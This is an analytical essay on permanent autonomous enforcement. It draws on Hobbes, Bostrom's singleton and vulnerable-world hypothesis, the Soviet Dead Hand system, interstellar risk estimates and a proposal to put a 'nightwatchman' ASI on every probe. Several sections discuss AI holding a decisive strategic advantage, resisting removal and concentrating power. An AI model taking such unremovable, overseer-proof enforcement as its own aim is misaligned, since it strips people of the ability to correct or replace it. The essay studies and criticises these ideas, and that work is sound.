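# Permanent autonomous enforcement: concentration of power, trust and the risk of war

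## What a permanent enforcement system is

A permanent enforcement system is an institution or machine that detects certain forbidden acts, stops or punishes them by force, and continues to do so for as long as there is anyone to police. Nobody has built one. Philosophers and AI researchers discuss the idea because some future technologies might let a small group kill everyone, and a ban on such technologies would have to hold everywhere and permanently. Most recent discussion assumes that machines would do the enforcing. They would need to be at least artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as capable humans, and perhaps artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human or human organisation.

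Suppose a government builds a machine that can find and stop anyone, anywhere, who tries to make a world-ending weapon. The machine has to be able to see into every laboratory and defeat any force guarding one. By changing only its instructions, the government can also use it to find and stop anyone who tries to remove that government from power.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) identifies the same overlap by working out how much surveillance a "dominant institution", one with uncontested military and economic superiority, would need to stay dominant. It would have to prevent others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating an institution of comparable strength, or leaving its domain to settle empty parts of space. Nearly everyone would want the ban on weapons, but the ban on comparable institutions would apply to a popular movement to replace the government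 as well as to a rogue army.

### Three features

Plenty of institutions enforce rules without raising this problem. The ones that raise it in full have three features:

1. The system can overpower everyone it polices, including all of them acting together.
2. It acts without human approval: machines detect, decide and act, and no person has to agree to each case.
3. Its builders have designed it to resist removal.

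The first feature depends heavily on the clause about acting together. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), begins his account of politics from the observation that the weakest person is strong enough to kill the strongest, either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. Every human ruler so far has been vulnerable in this way, but a system with the first feature would not be, so nobody could use force to stop its misuse. The feature is close to what writers on AI call a decisive strategic advantage, which means enough superiority to impose one's will on all rivals and to keep that position. Whoever commands a finished system has such an advantage. Without the first feature, the system can still impose heavy losses on anyone who commits a forbidden act, but a strong enough coalition can commit the act anyway or destroy the system.

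An autonomous enforcement system needs no approval for each case, but it may still have an owner who wrote its rules and can rewrite them. That owner no longer needs other people's help to enforce the rules. Stead and Hobbs (2026), in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, point out that heads of state have always relied on generals, intelligence services and senior officials who could turn on them, and that ordinary people have had leverage over their rulers through their labour and military service. Automated armies and law enforcement would weaken both checks. Autonomy also removes the person who might notice that an alarm is false. Without autonomy, the system would be something like an empire with a very good police force, whose orders pass through people who can refuse them. That gives some protection, though it is unclear how much, since soldiers and police have carried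 out many terrible orders.

The third feature, permanence, turns a bad rule or a bad owner into lock-in, a state in which a rule, value or holder of power becomes very unlikely to change for a very long time. *AGI and Lock-in* gives a more exact definition, under which a feature of the world locks in at a given moment if its long-run fate was notably uncertain before that moment and much less uncertain afterwards. Lock-in in this sense need not be bad, and the paper's examples of what an AGI-based institution could preserve include a ban on weapons of mass destruction. A system without permanence is closer to an emergency power, which is dangerous while it lasts.

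The third feature does not quite follow from the first. Nobody can remove by force a system that can overpower everybody, but such a system could still have an expiry date, or an off switch in the hands of an elected assembly. That limit might not hold, however. Hobbes argues that the sovereign is not subject to the civil laws, because a ruler who can repeal a law is free of it whenever he likes: "he that is bound to himself only is not bound". A supreme human ruler who promises to step down has therefore promised very little. The builders of a machine might do better by fixing rules that neither they nor the machine can alter later. Such rules would bind the owner, but nobody could correct them, so the same property that guards against a corrupt owner would make an honest mistake permanent. It therefore matters a great deal whether the system is designed to resist control only by the people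 it polices or by its owner as well.

The timing of enforcement also matters. An enforcer can punish a forbidden act afterwards, which works mainly by frightening others, or stop the act before it happens. To stop acts in advance, it has to find the offender in time and win on every occasion, whereas to punish afterwards it only has to be able to hurt the offender. A demand for enforcement in advance therefore comes close to demanding the first feature, as well as a great deal of surveillance.

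### Leviathan, the minimal state and the singleton

Political philosophy contains older, related ideas. For Hobbes, people without a common power live in a state of war, because whoever keeps a promise first has no assurance that the other side will do the same. "Covenants, without the sword, are but words", he writes. His solution is for everyone to agree with everyone else to hand their strength to one man or one assembly, which creates the commonwealth, or Leviathan. He thinks a temporary arrangement is not enough, because people who unite under one command for a single war start fighting each other once the enemy has gone. Leviathan thus has the first feature, at least in aspiration, and Hobbes gives a reason for wanting something like the third. It lacks autonomy because it relies on people to do the enforcing.

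In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) defends only a minimal state, one that protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. He argues that any more extensive state violates people's rights. Nozick identifies the minimal state with the night-watchman state of classical liberal theory, and a 2026 proposal uses the name Nightwatchman for an ASI that every interstellar probe would carry to enforce a short universal code. The comparison is useful mainly as a warning that even a short list of rules can require great force to enforce. A rule such as "nobody may build a weapon that can destroy a civilisation" may require more force than any government has ever had.

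The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the most general term, "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic or even a moral code that everyone adopts because its followers favour one another. Bostrom also describes a superintelligent machine that those living under it would hardly notice, a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" such as basic security. This is very nearly a permanent enforcement system on a world scale. Other singletons fit less closely. A world republic run by officials, for example, is not autonomous.

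Bostrom argues that a singleton could solve coordination problems, especially arms races, that many independent powers may be unable to solve. He counts the loss of some ordinary safeguards against it. When one state among many goes wrong, its rivals may overtake it, its people may emigrate, and reformers can follow the example of better-run neighbours. A bad singleton would lack these safeguards because there would be no other states. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within itself, which helps somewhat, but only for as long as the singleton stays good.

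### Four hard cases

The definition would be of little use if every effective institution satisfied it, or if nothing did. Four cases test it.

| Case | Can it overpower everyone it polices? | Does it act without human approval? | Does it resist removal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National police force | Individuals and gangs, yes; a whole population, no | No | No; a government can reorganise or disband it |
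| Nuclear inspectors who report but cannot compel | No | No | No; the host state can expel them |
| The Soviet "Dead Hand" | No | Perhaps, once humans have switched it on | Against an enemy strike, yes; against its own government, no |
| Treaty backed by mutual threats | No; each side can only hurt the others | Usually no | No; any party can leave and take the consequences |

A police force counts as partly supreme, which seems right. Nozick notes that a state can exist while the Mafia and other groups inside its borders also use force. The state claims the sole right to decide who may use force and when. It can usually enforce that claim against one offender at a time, but it would fail against most of the population at once. If a government replaced its officers with machines that answered only to the head of state, the force would become more autonomous and probably much more supreme,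 because the officers' own doubts are part of what limits the police now.

An enforcement system can stop or punish violations. Inspectors who can count the fuel in a reactor and report a shortfall, but cannot compel anyone, do not qualify. Automating their work completely, with cameras, seals and software, would hardly increase the danger of tyranny, because autonomy is alarming mostly when a system can also use force.

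The Dead Hand, also known as Perimeter, is a real system that may come close to having the second feature. It is meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation if an attack kills the leadership in Moscow. The American nuclear analyst Bruce Blair reconstructed how it works from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. According to Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, the general staff activates the system in a crisis by sending part of the launch codes to a special radio station, which can then function on its own. If devices at the station register a break in communication with the general staff and detect nuclear explosions nearby, the system forms a launch order and transmits it to command rockets up to 600 miles away. The rockets launch automatically, fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, and broadcast the order to the missiles below. A small team at the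 station carries out mechanical procedures, and the crews in the field may have no part in the launch.

It is uncertain whether anyone in that chain can say no, and the witnesses contradict each other. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a collection of interviews with Cold War planners, records General Varfolomei Korobushin saying in December 1992 that the system was in place and that nobody would need to push a button, although it was switched on only in a crisis. Nine months later the missile engineer Viktor Surikov told John Hines, in *Interview with Viktor M Surikov* (1993), that he and his subordinates had designed the automatic trigger, but that Marshal Akhromeev, then probably chief of the general staff, had rejected it on Korobushin's advice. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, places three duty officers in the bunker when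 the system entered service in 1985. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, notes that Perimeter's capabilities remain unknown, although the commander of Russia's rocket forces confirmed in 2011 that it exists and is on duty.

The question came up again in September 2026. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) drew on Russian procurement papers about a command bunker in the Urals. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, answered that Russia had never deactivated the system and that nothing in the evidence suggests the upgrade changed its basic principles. But Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, reports that, according to one of its developers, the modernised system can proceed without the final human decision once it is active in the relevant mode. That claim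 comes from one person and doesn't fit easily with Podvig's reading. The safest description is that people decide whether to switch the system on, and that it may or may not need a human decision after that.

Even if the Dead Hand is as automatic as any account claims, it falls well short of the definition. It cannot prevent the act it punishes, and it cannot impose anything on the United States beyond the threat of destruction. Its command rockets sat in hardened silos, so an enemy would have had trouble removing it, but Moscow can leave it off. It still shows the risk of autonomy. A RAND report on inadvertent nuclear conflict treats a false indication of attack by the Dead Hand as one of three main scenarios. Blair writes that US commanders long had authority to order retaliation in similar circumstances, after losing contact with national leaders and seeing signs of nuclear explosions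 on American soil. The American arrangement does the same job, but it requires a person to believe the signs before ordering retaliation.

The last case is a treaty that each party keeps because the others would retaliate. Hobbes described kings as living in a similar condition, like gladiators with their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on one another. In the nuclear version, as Ryabikhin describes it, any state considering an attack on a nuclear power must assume that retaliation is inevitable, so commanders regard nuclear war as suicidal. Because no enforcer stands above the parties, none of them can use the arrangement to rule the rest, but they can also punish a violation only after it happens. Hobbes thought kings needed a Leviathan above them less than private persons do, because their armed rivalry still protects their subjects' industry. Anyone who wants to extend his argument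 from individuals to states has to explain what has changed since he wrote, and the usual explanation is nuclear weapons.

### Misuse, agreement and war

Three objections to permanent enforcement are often raised together, but they concern different stages. The first is that once the system is finished, its owner or the machine itself could misuse it against the people it was supposed to protect. The second is that states that differ on nearly everything might not agree to one enforcer and one set of rules when the system is founded. The third is the risk of war before the system is complete, when a rival can see it coming and still act against it.

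Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A machine that nobody could misuse might still lead to war if rivals could not check that it was safe. Unanimous agreement would remove most of the motive for war but would not reduce the danger of misuse. The questions of agreement and war are connected, however, because Hobbes allowed only two ways of acquiring sovereign power, agreement and force, and a determined builder who cannot get agreement has only force left. Bostrom warns that creating a singleton by force could be costly and risky when opposing powers are still strong, and adds that trying to prevent one can be too.

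## The argument that some dangers require enforcement in advance

Governments mostly punish crimes after the fact, which works tolerably well because a society can survive many murders and frauds. The argument for enforcement in advance concerns acts that a society could not survive even once, or could not survive as often as people would commit them. The best-known version is about life on one planet. A more recent version is about a civilisation spread over many stars, and it leads to much harsher demands.

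### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are technologies that do both good and harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and technologies cannot be uninvented.

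His main illustration is an imagined history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Making a bomb from it takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In the imagined history, a piece of glass, some metal and a battery would have been enough. Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would soon have found the same method. A government could have closed the physics departments, but the dismissed students would have wondered why, and some would have guessed correctly.

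Set out as premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Technological development will continue.
2. If it does, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".
3. No gentler remedy protects against every capability of this kind.
4. General protection therefore requires extremely effective policing in advance, strong global governance, or both.

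The second premise is the hypothesis itself. Bostrom leaves open whether it is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

The semi-anarchic default condition has three parts. First, states cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes. Second, the world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. Third, motives vary as widely as they do today. Many people and states act from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

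There are four types of vulnerability. In Type-1, destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want to cause it can, as would happen if nuclear weapons were easy to make. In Type-2a, powerful actors have strong reasons to do enormous damage, as they would if a superpower could strike first and escape nearly unharmed. In Type-2b, a great many people each gain from a slightly harmful act, and the harm adds up to catastrophe, as it could if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is. In Type-0, well-meaning people go ahead with a technology that carries a hidden and fatal risk.

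Only the Type-1 cases and, between states, the Type-2a cases support enforcement in advance. A government can penalise polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape, because emissions take time to build up. An enforcer cannot stop a hidden danger that it does not know to forbid.

### From the hypothesis to the Panopticon

Bostrom spends much of the paper on the third premise. Stopping all invention would be nearly impossible, and he thinks the resulting stagnation would also be an existential catastrophe. Slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones helps, but not where destruction permanently has the advantage over protection. Punishment does not deter the apocalyptic residual. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it, which would mean over 8,000 people today. Persuasion does little better, since halving the residual might cut Type-1 risk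 by only 5% or 10%. This is because nobody knows whether the next weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone, and over most of that range half the residual would still be more than enough to cause a catastrophe.

The remaining option is to watch everyone. In Bostrom's sketch of such a system, the "High-tech Panopticon", each person wears a "freedom tag" round the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. It has all the surveillance that autonomous enforcement would need, but it is not autonomous, because an officer reviews each alarm.

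Surveillance of individuals does not restrain the governments that carry it out. For Type-2a dangers, Bostrom imagines a world authority that orders states to dismantle their weapons and inspects them, or that keeps a nuclear arsenal in case a state rearms. He adds that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, a single superpower would be enough if it could impose a scheme on all other states in an emergency.

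Someone could publish a cheap method of mass destruction within days of the laboratory result behind it, while a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. The system might therefore have to exist before the discovery, at least on standby. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that building it creates a risk even if nobody intends to activate it.

He also warns that such powers could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority hunt down dissent, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology could end political progress. He concludes that the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger policing and global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. Its strength depends on how probable the hypothesis is. In practice he would begin with narrower measures, such as vetting laboratory staff and having a few closely monitored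 companies synthesise DNA for everybody else. Critics often misread the Panopticon as his recommendation, although he invites the misreading in the paper's opening summary, where he writes that a general capacity to protect against such inventions "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance".

### Is there a black ball, and would it come with an antidote?

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) takes the hypothesis seriously, but in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* he also formulates a rival, the "Friendly World Hypothesis". It holds that even under present conditions of government, people are extremely unlikely to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable. He thinks many technologists assume this without arguing for it. No ordinary experiment could decide between the two hypotheses, since both concern all the technologies that could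 ever exist.

Nielsen instead gives an example of how a vulnerable world could look safe to its inhabitants. The example is a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium grains, each with a thin coat of inert oxide. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire, because carbon dioxide smothers flames. Then somebody learns enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a hot spark. The magnesium ignites and burns hot enough to break down the surrounding carbon dioxide. This releases oxygen, which feeds the fire, and it spreads across the planet. Nielsen has done only basic checks of the chemistry. The example weakens the argument that somebody would have noticed such a danger on Earth by now, though it is not evidence that one exists.

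He also does not dismiss surveillance. He asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it detects catastrophic threats and leaves liberties at least as well protected as they are today. He offers no design and suspects there are other solutions.

Enthusiasts for fast technological progress dispute the third premise, arguing that dangerous inventions usually have antidotes. Cheap vaccines, better masks or engineered immunity, for example, could defeat an engineered virus. If so, the safest policy may be to let many people invent quickly, so that the antidote arrives with the danger or soon after it. Clumsy regulation would delay antidotes too. A ban on enriching uranium with lasers, for instance, would bind companies that want fuel for power stations more than governments that want bombs. These critics also doubt that a state able to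 protect everyone would do so, since many governments subsidise fossil fuels when they could tax them.

The antidote argument doesn't adequately account for the difficulty of deploying a defence once it has been invented. An attacker has to succeed only once, in one place, but a vaccine has to reach nearly everyone in time. A virus that masks and vaccines can reliably contain also doesn't meet the definition of a black ball. The complaint about governments is harder to answer, because Bostrom explains what a sufficiently capable authority could do but says much less about why it would do it.

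The astronomer Milan Ćirković would rather act on dangerous technologies themselves and on the people who might develop them. His paper *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes mapping possible technologies to find those that could destroy civilisation before anyone develops them, though such a map could also help people who want to destroy it. The paper also suggests that totalitarianism creates many of these people, in which case an oppressive Panopticon would produce the offenders it was built to catch. Its main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. The suggestion is plausible, but we cannot tell from a novel how large the effect is.

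### A civilisation spread over many stars

If people settled other planets, an asteroid or a nuclear war on one planet would leave the others unharmed. Jordan Stone (2025) argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that settlement does not protect against dangers that propagate themselves, and that every new settlement is one more place where such a danger could start.

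Vacuum decay is the clearest example. The vacuum, the state that the fundamental fields occupy in empty space, may be only "metastable", meaning that a lower-energy state exists but an energy barrier separates the two. If a large enough bubble of the lower-energy state formed, it would expand at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

Suppose that each of N star systems has the same small probability p of starting such a disaster in any one century, independently of the rest. A single system gets through a century without doing so with probability 1 − p. All of them get through t centuries with probability (1 − p)^(N·t), so the chance of at least one disaster is

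1 − (1 − p)^(N·t)

Stone presents this as a graph, adapted from a talk by the philosopher Toby Ord. If p is one in a billion and N is 100 million, the chance that a disaster has started somewhere is about 9.5% after one century and about 95% after 30. A bubble would still take up to about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, and nobody could do anything about it in the meantime.

The formula matters only if there is something to start. Stone gives his best guesses for ten threats. The last column multiplies his two figures, and the threats stand in order of the result:

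| Threat | Chance that it is real | Chance that it would end a galactic civilisation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Machines that copy themselves | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| War with aliens | 75% | 90% | 68% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Strange matter that converts ordinary matter on contact | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Collapse of society or of its values | 10% | 100% | 10% |
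| Decaying subatomic particles, altered laws of physics, contact with other universes (each) | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% | 5% |

He gives no threat 100% on both counts, but he thinks it extremely likely that at least one of the ten is both real and fatal. If the threats were independent, the chance of that would be 99.6% by his numbers.

A governance system able to prevent all this would, on Stone's account, have to meet six requirements:

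1. It spreads ahead of civilisation, or at least along with it.
2. Nobody can overthrow, manipulate, sidestep or avoid it.
3. It knows every route to a galaxy-ending catastrophe or to astronomical suffering.
4. It can observe any activity that lies on one of those routes.
5. It has the power to stop anyone from completing one.
6. It can find emerging alien civilisations and either bring them in or work with them.

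Stone remarks that the third, fourth and fifth requirements together "basically describe God", and admits that the whole has "very authoritarian vibes". A system that met all the requirements could overpower everyone, and nobody could remove it. It would also have to act autonomously, because an enforcer that waited years for permission from another star would usually be too late. Stone includes suffering because a civilisation locked into an agonising state might be worse than none, and he considers a back door that would let the catastrophe happen if the system failed to prevent such a state. That back door fits badly with the second requirement. Stone does not treat the system as the only option, since humanity could also stay at home or reflect for a long time before sending anyone.

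### Do the premises hold?

Much of the argument depends on vacuum decay, about which physicists disagree deeply. Stone also led a survey on theposited danger, *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025), which received replies from 20 of the 105 researchers identified as having relevant expertise. On average, they put the probability that our vacuum is metastable at 45.6%, but seven said 70% or more, seven said 10% or less, and six chose 50%, often to mean that nobody can know.

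The second question was whether arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger decay in a metastable vacuum. Eleven of the 20 respondents answered 0%, and five answered between 90% and 100%. The paper reports a mean of 18.8%, but those five answers alone would bring the mean to at least 22.5%. The split is more informative than the mean in any case. Stone and colleagues suspect that some respondents leaned towards low numbers because they feared headlines about dangerous particle colliders.

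Each camp relies on a questionable argument. Several of those who answered 0% reasoned that if anything could trigger decay, the hot early universe or some later natural event would already have done so. Nielsen points out a general weakness in this reasoning: natural processes produce arrangements of matter at random, while an engineer who understands the problem can build the dangerous one deliberately. *Destroying the universe*, an essay on the physics of triggering decay, supports his point by noting that cosmic rays have tested violent collisions between two particles, but never between many particles at once.

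Those who answered near 100% reasoned that sufficiently advanced technology can do whatever physics permits. But the equations of physics also permit things nobody could ever build, such as a black hole far heavier than all the matter in the observable universe. According to *Destroying the universe*, setting off vacuum decay through the Higgs field would take less than a kilojoule of energy, but the energy would have to arrive as a tiny, perfectly coordinated shell of Higgs particles moving inwards, which no known tool comes close to producing. The essay puts the chance that we live in a metastable vacuum at about 90% and the chance that a galactic civilisation could trigger its decay at about 25%.

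The cumulative probability cannot exceed that 25%, because if nobody can trigger decay, p is zero in every star system, however many there are. The formula turns a small p into near-certainty only if the danger is possible. A one-in-four chance that any advanced settlement could destroy nearly everything is still a serious concern.

Critics also dispute the other rows of the table. Stone's 50% for vacuum decay is the probability that it can happen at all. It is also the probability of someone causing it only if anything that can happen can be triggered. Societal collapse is a very broad category, and a collapse need not spread beyond where it begins. The passage quoted in support of self-replicating machines describes them killing young civilisations that cannot yet fight back, but an advanced civilisation could probably detect and destroy them. The rows for superintelligence and aliens hold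 only if attackers beat defenders at the limit of technology.

Stone believes that attackers have the advantage over defenders, since it takes centuries to build a country and an hour to destroy one with nuclear weapons, but he says that most people he has discussed it with disagree. The critics reply that destroying something far away means concentrating energy into a narrow beam or a fast projectile, which a target can dodge by moving unpredictably. Dodging seems to work against lasers but not against vacuum decay. Assuming that defence wins removes the three rows about machines, superintelligence and aliens. Removing societal collapse as well and lowering vacuum decay to 25% brings the combined figure down from 99.6% to about 56%. Much of the remaining 56% comes from rows where Stone entered a nominal 10% because the physics is so speculative.

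The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that the systems act independently. In a comment on Stone's essay, a reader objects that humanity will almost certainly create superintelligence before it has an interstellar civilisation, so the settled regions will already be under a superintelligent government. Stone answers that the first mission able to seed further missions is the one that matters, and it might leave earlier. He cites a forecast with a median date of 2248 for an interstellar mission, though he grants that faster ships could probably catch up with the first settlers. If many systems think and act alike, there are effectively fewer actors. With 100,000 actors instead of 100 million, and the same p, it takes three million years to reach 95%. But systems that share a government also share its mistakes, and the objection relies on a government much like the enforcer that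 Stone says the settlers need.

Also, p need not stay constant. If the danger halved every century as people grew wiser or their values converged, the chance of a disaster ever starting would be about 18% on the numbers above, however long the civilisation lasted. Goodwill alone may not reduce the danger in this way. *Vacuum Decay*, a forum post about the survey, mentions defence, threats made to gain supremacy, and the wish to end astronomical suffering as reasons for triggering decay on purpose. Stone thinks the wish to end suffering is the most likely motive for starting a galaxy-ending disaster, and two settlements that agree suffering is terrible could still disagree about whether to end the universe to stop it.

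Part of civilisation might move out of a disaster's reach. Readers of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum discussed whether very fast probes leaving in opposite directions could escape each other's disasters. Because speeds do not simply add in relativity, two probes that each leave at 70% of the speed of light recede from each other at 94% of it, so a signal or a bubble can still catch up. The expansion of space eventually cuts regions off from one another, but only after many billions of years, and the survivors would be a thin outer shell that was still fleeing.

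*Destroying the universe* models this case. Settlers spread at the speed of light, disasters begin at random among the galaxies they settle, and each disaster spreads as a bubble at the same speed. When the expected number of disasters is large, the share of galaxies that survives is about 12 divided by that number. If 1,200 disasters were expected, roughly 1% of galaxies would survive, nearly all at the frontier. Settlers who travelled more slowly than light would do worse.

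### How reliable prevention would have to be

If the premises hold, the numbers used above imply an average of three attempts over thirty centuries. Keeping the total risk below 1% would then require stopping about 299 of every 300 attempts. Over a million centuries, the expected number of attempts rises to 100,000, and the same limit would allow only about one failure in ten million attempts. Punishment afterwards would help only by deterring people, and some of the people in question are beyond deterring. If the argument is sound, it therefore supports stopping the acts beforehand, very reliably, with the means in place before the dangerous capability spreads.

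The argument supports reliable prevention, but not necessarily a single enforcer. If two enforcers each stopped 95% of attempts and their failures were independent, together they would stop 99.75%, which is enough for the thirty centuries. On Earth, the argument requires every state to police its own territory to a very high standard. Separate governments might manage that under a treaty with inspections, and Bostrom himself suggests surveillance that could run only with the permission of several independent parties. For settlements around other stars, some of Stone's critics expect AI monitors to travel with the settlers, which leaves open whether all the monitors would answer to one authority. The case for one supreme enforcer needs the further premise that separate enforcers would leave gaps between them, fail for the same reasons, or end up fighting each other.

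## The nightwatchman proposal and its rivals

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world should handle very advanced AI, published *A nightwatchman on every probe* in 2026. The paper proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry an ASI, the nightwatchman, which would settle with the colonists and stop them from doing a few extremely dangerous things. The colonists would govern themselves in everything else. The enforcer would therefore consist of many separate machines that all apply the same rules.

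### Why the enforcer has to travel

A state on Earth can punish offenders because it hears about crimes fairly quickly and can usually reach the criminals. Neither would be possible between galaxies. Forethought argues that if an aggressor conquered an inhabited galaxy, the neighbouring galaxies might need millions of years to find out and prepare a response. Each would also prefer to spend its resources on its own defences and leave punishment to others. In a footnote, Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months, the time a nineteenth-century ship might take from England to Australia. A message to the nearest star takes more than four years.

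The proposal addresses risks that remain even if colonies do not conquer one another. If defence is easier than attack in space, each colony can live in peace behind its own defences, but it could still harm all the others. It could race for unclaimed resources, burning up the energy of stars to push its probes slightly closer to the speed of light. It could set off vacuum decay or some other disaster that spreads. It could also create suffering on an astronomical scale, and its strong defences would prevent outsiders from stepping in.

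Forethought uses the cumulative-risk argument to conclude that some colony will eventually do one of these things, though a footnote exempts disasters such as vacuum decay, which may be physically impossible. The exemption affects how strict the enforcer has to be, because an enforcer that prevented most of the wasteful racing and suffering would largely succeed, while preventing most attempts at vacuum decay might achieve nothing.

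### What the nightwatchman would do

The nightwatchman proposal comes from a passing remark in the space governance supplement to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) published in July. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, and the supplement discusses how people might then divide up the galaxies. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says the team kept such material out of the main text for fear that policymakers in Washington would find it too strange. The supplement suggests putting a "nightwatchman ASI" on every colonising probe to stop colonies from seizing resources that belong to others. Forethought would also have the machine prevent galactic disasters and astronomical suffering. Forethought also credits an earlier forum comment by Avi Parrack, which described a very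 capable system whose restraint people could verify.

The proposal depends on sending the nightwatchmen out in time. Forethought would accept a delay in settling space so that people could choose the design and the rules after long reflection. The delay might last until technology is close to its final limits, when people would know which dangers to guard against. Some probes could safely leave without a nightwatchman, such as slow ones that cannot copy themselves. But nobody knows at what point a probe becomes dangerous, and a nightwatchman sent later might never catch up with a rogue colony, or might be defeated by it on arrival.

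Once a colony exists, its nightwatchman keeps a decisive strategic advantage over it. To do that, it may have to monitor the growth of industry and the creation of any new ASI, which would have to be either aligned to the nightwatchman or unable to interfere with it. This is a heavy restriction, because colonists could never build a mind capable of defeating the nightwatchman, whatever they wanted it for. If the colony kept growing, its nightwatchman would have to grow too.

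The nightwatchman also lets no probe leave without a copy of itself, and it can hold back probes that break rules against racing. The system spreads by itself, because every colony descends from one that already had a nightwatchman. A failure can spread too, because a colony that escaped control could send out probes without nightwatchmen, and the colonies they founded could do the same.

The universal code has three rules: respect property rights, do not destroy the universe, and do not create astronomical suffering. To enforce it, the nightwatchman or a trusted delegate would probably have to audit how colonists use computing power and other resources. Forethought asks for "100% reliability", but in a footnote relaxes this to an expected number of failures far below one across all civilisations and the whole future. This is still extremely strict. A billion galaxies with a million settled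 star systems each would need 10^15 nightwatchmen. To keep the expected number of failures at 0.01, each could have at most a one in 10^17 chance of ever failing. Forethought accepts that perfect reliability is out of reach today, but hopes that backups, error correction and formally verified software, which is mathematically proven to meet its specification, might eventually achieve it. Backups protect against random breakdowns but not against a design mistake that they all share, and a proof does not correct a mistake in the specification.

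The nightwatchman could also have two optional functions. The first is enforcing contracts between colonies that choose to use it. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to spend resources on "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, if Andy in the Andromeda galaxy runs copies of Earl. From a distance, computers running Earl look much like computers running hedonium. If Andy cheated, Earl would keep his own side of the bargain for two million years before finding out. A nightwatchman at each end could check that both were complying and compel them if they weren't. The second optional function is taxation, to pay for public goods such as scientific research or defence against aliens.

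Enforcing contracts would give colonists a reason to want a nightwatchman, which the prohibitions alone may not. But it would also require the machine to inspect them more closely. To enforce Andy's contract with Earl, it would have to monitor what Andy's computers are computing, which it could ignore if it only had to prevent vacuum decay.

The rules could change after departure. If everyone voted for a new prohibition, or somebody discovered a new way to destroy the universe, a legitimate authority would send an update to every nightwatchman. Forethought leaves open who would vote and how. It also notes that the expansion of the universe will eventually carry distant settlements beyond the reach of any message. It doesn't expect this to matter much for new dangers, because people will probably have finished most of the relevant science before leaving. That answer is reasonable for physics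 but weaker for ethics, because people might decide a million years after departure that some practice is intolerable, or that an existing prohibition was a mistake, and some colonies would never hear of the decision.

The nightwatchmen could also switch themselves off once every reachable star system has settlers and galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another. A disaster in one galaxy could then no longer spread to others. Forethought suggests that the vast majority of lives might come after this point, so only a small fraction of people would ever live under surveillance. But the switch-off would end the protection against astronomical suffering, and no other galaxy could intervene if the inhabitants of one later turned cruel.

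### The drawbacks Forethought concedes

Forethought describes the proposal as "a lock-in event". A code that is too broad and too hard to change could stop moral and social progress. If it is too narrow, rogue actors will find a way round its wording, and if it is too easy to change, they may rewrite it. The essay does not say how broad or how easy to change the code should be to avoid both dangers, only that people should decide on the final code, if there ever is one, after careful reflection.

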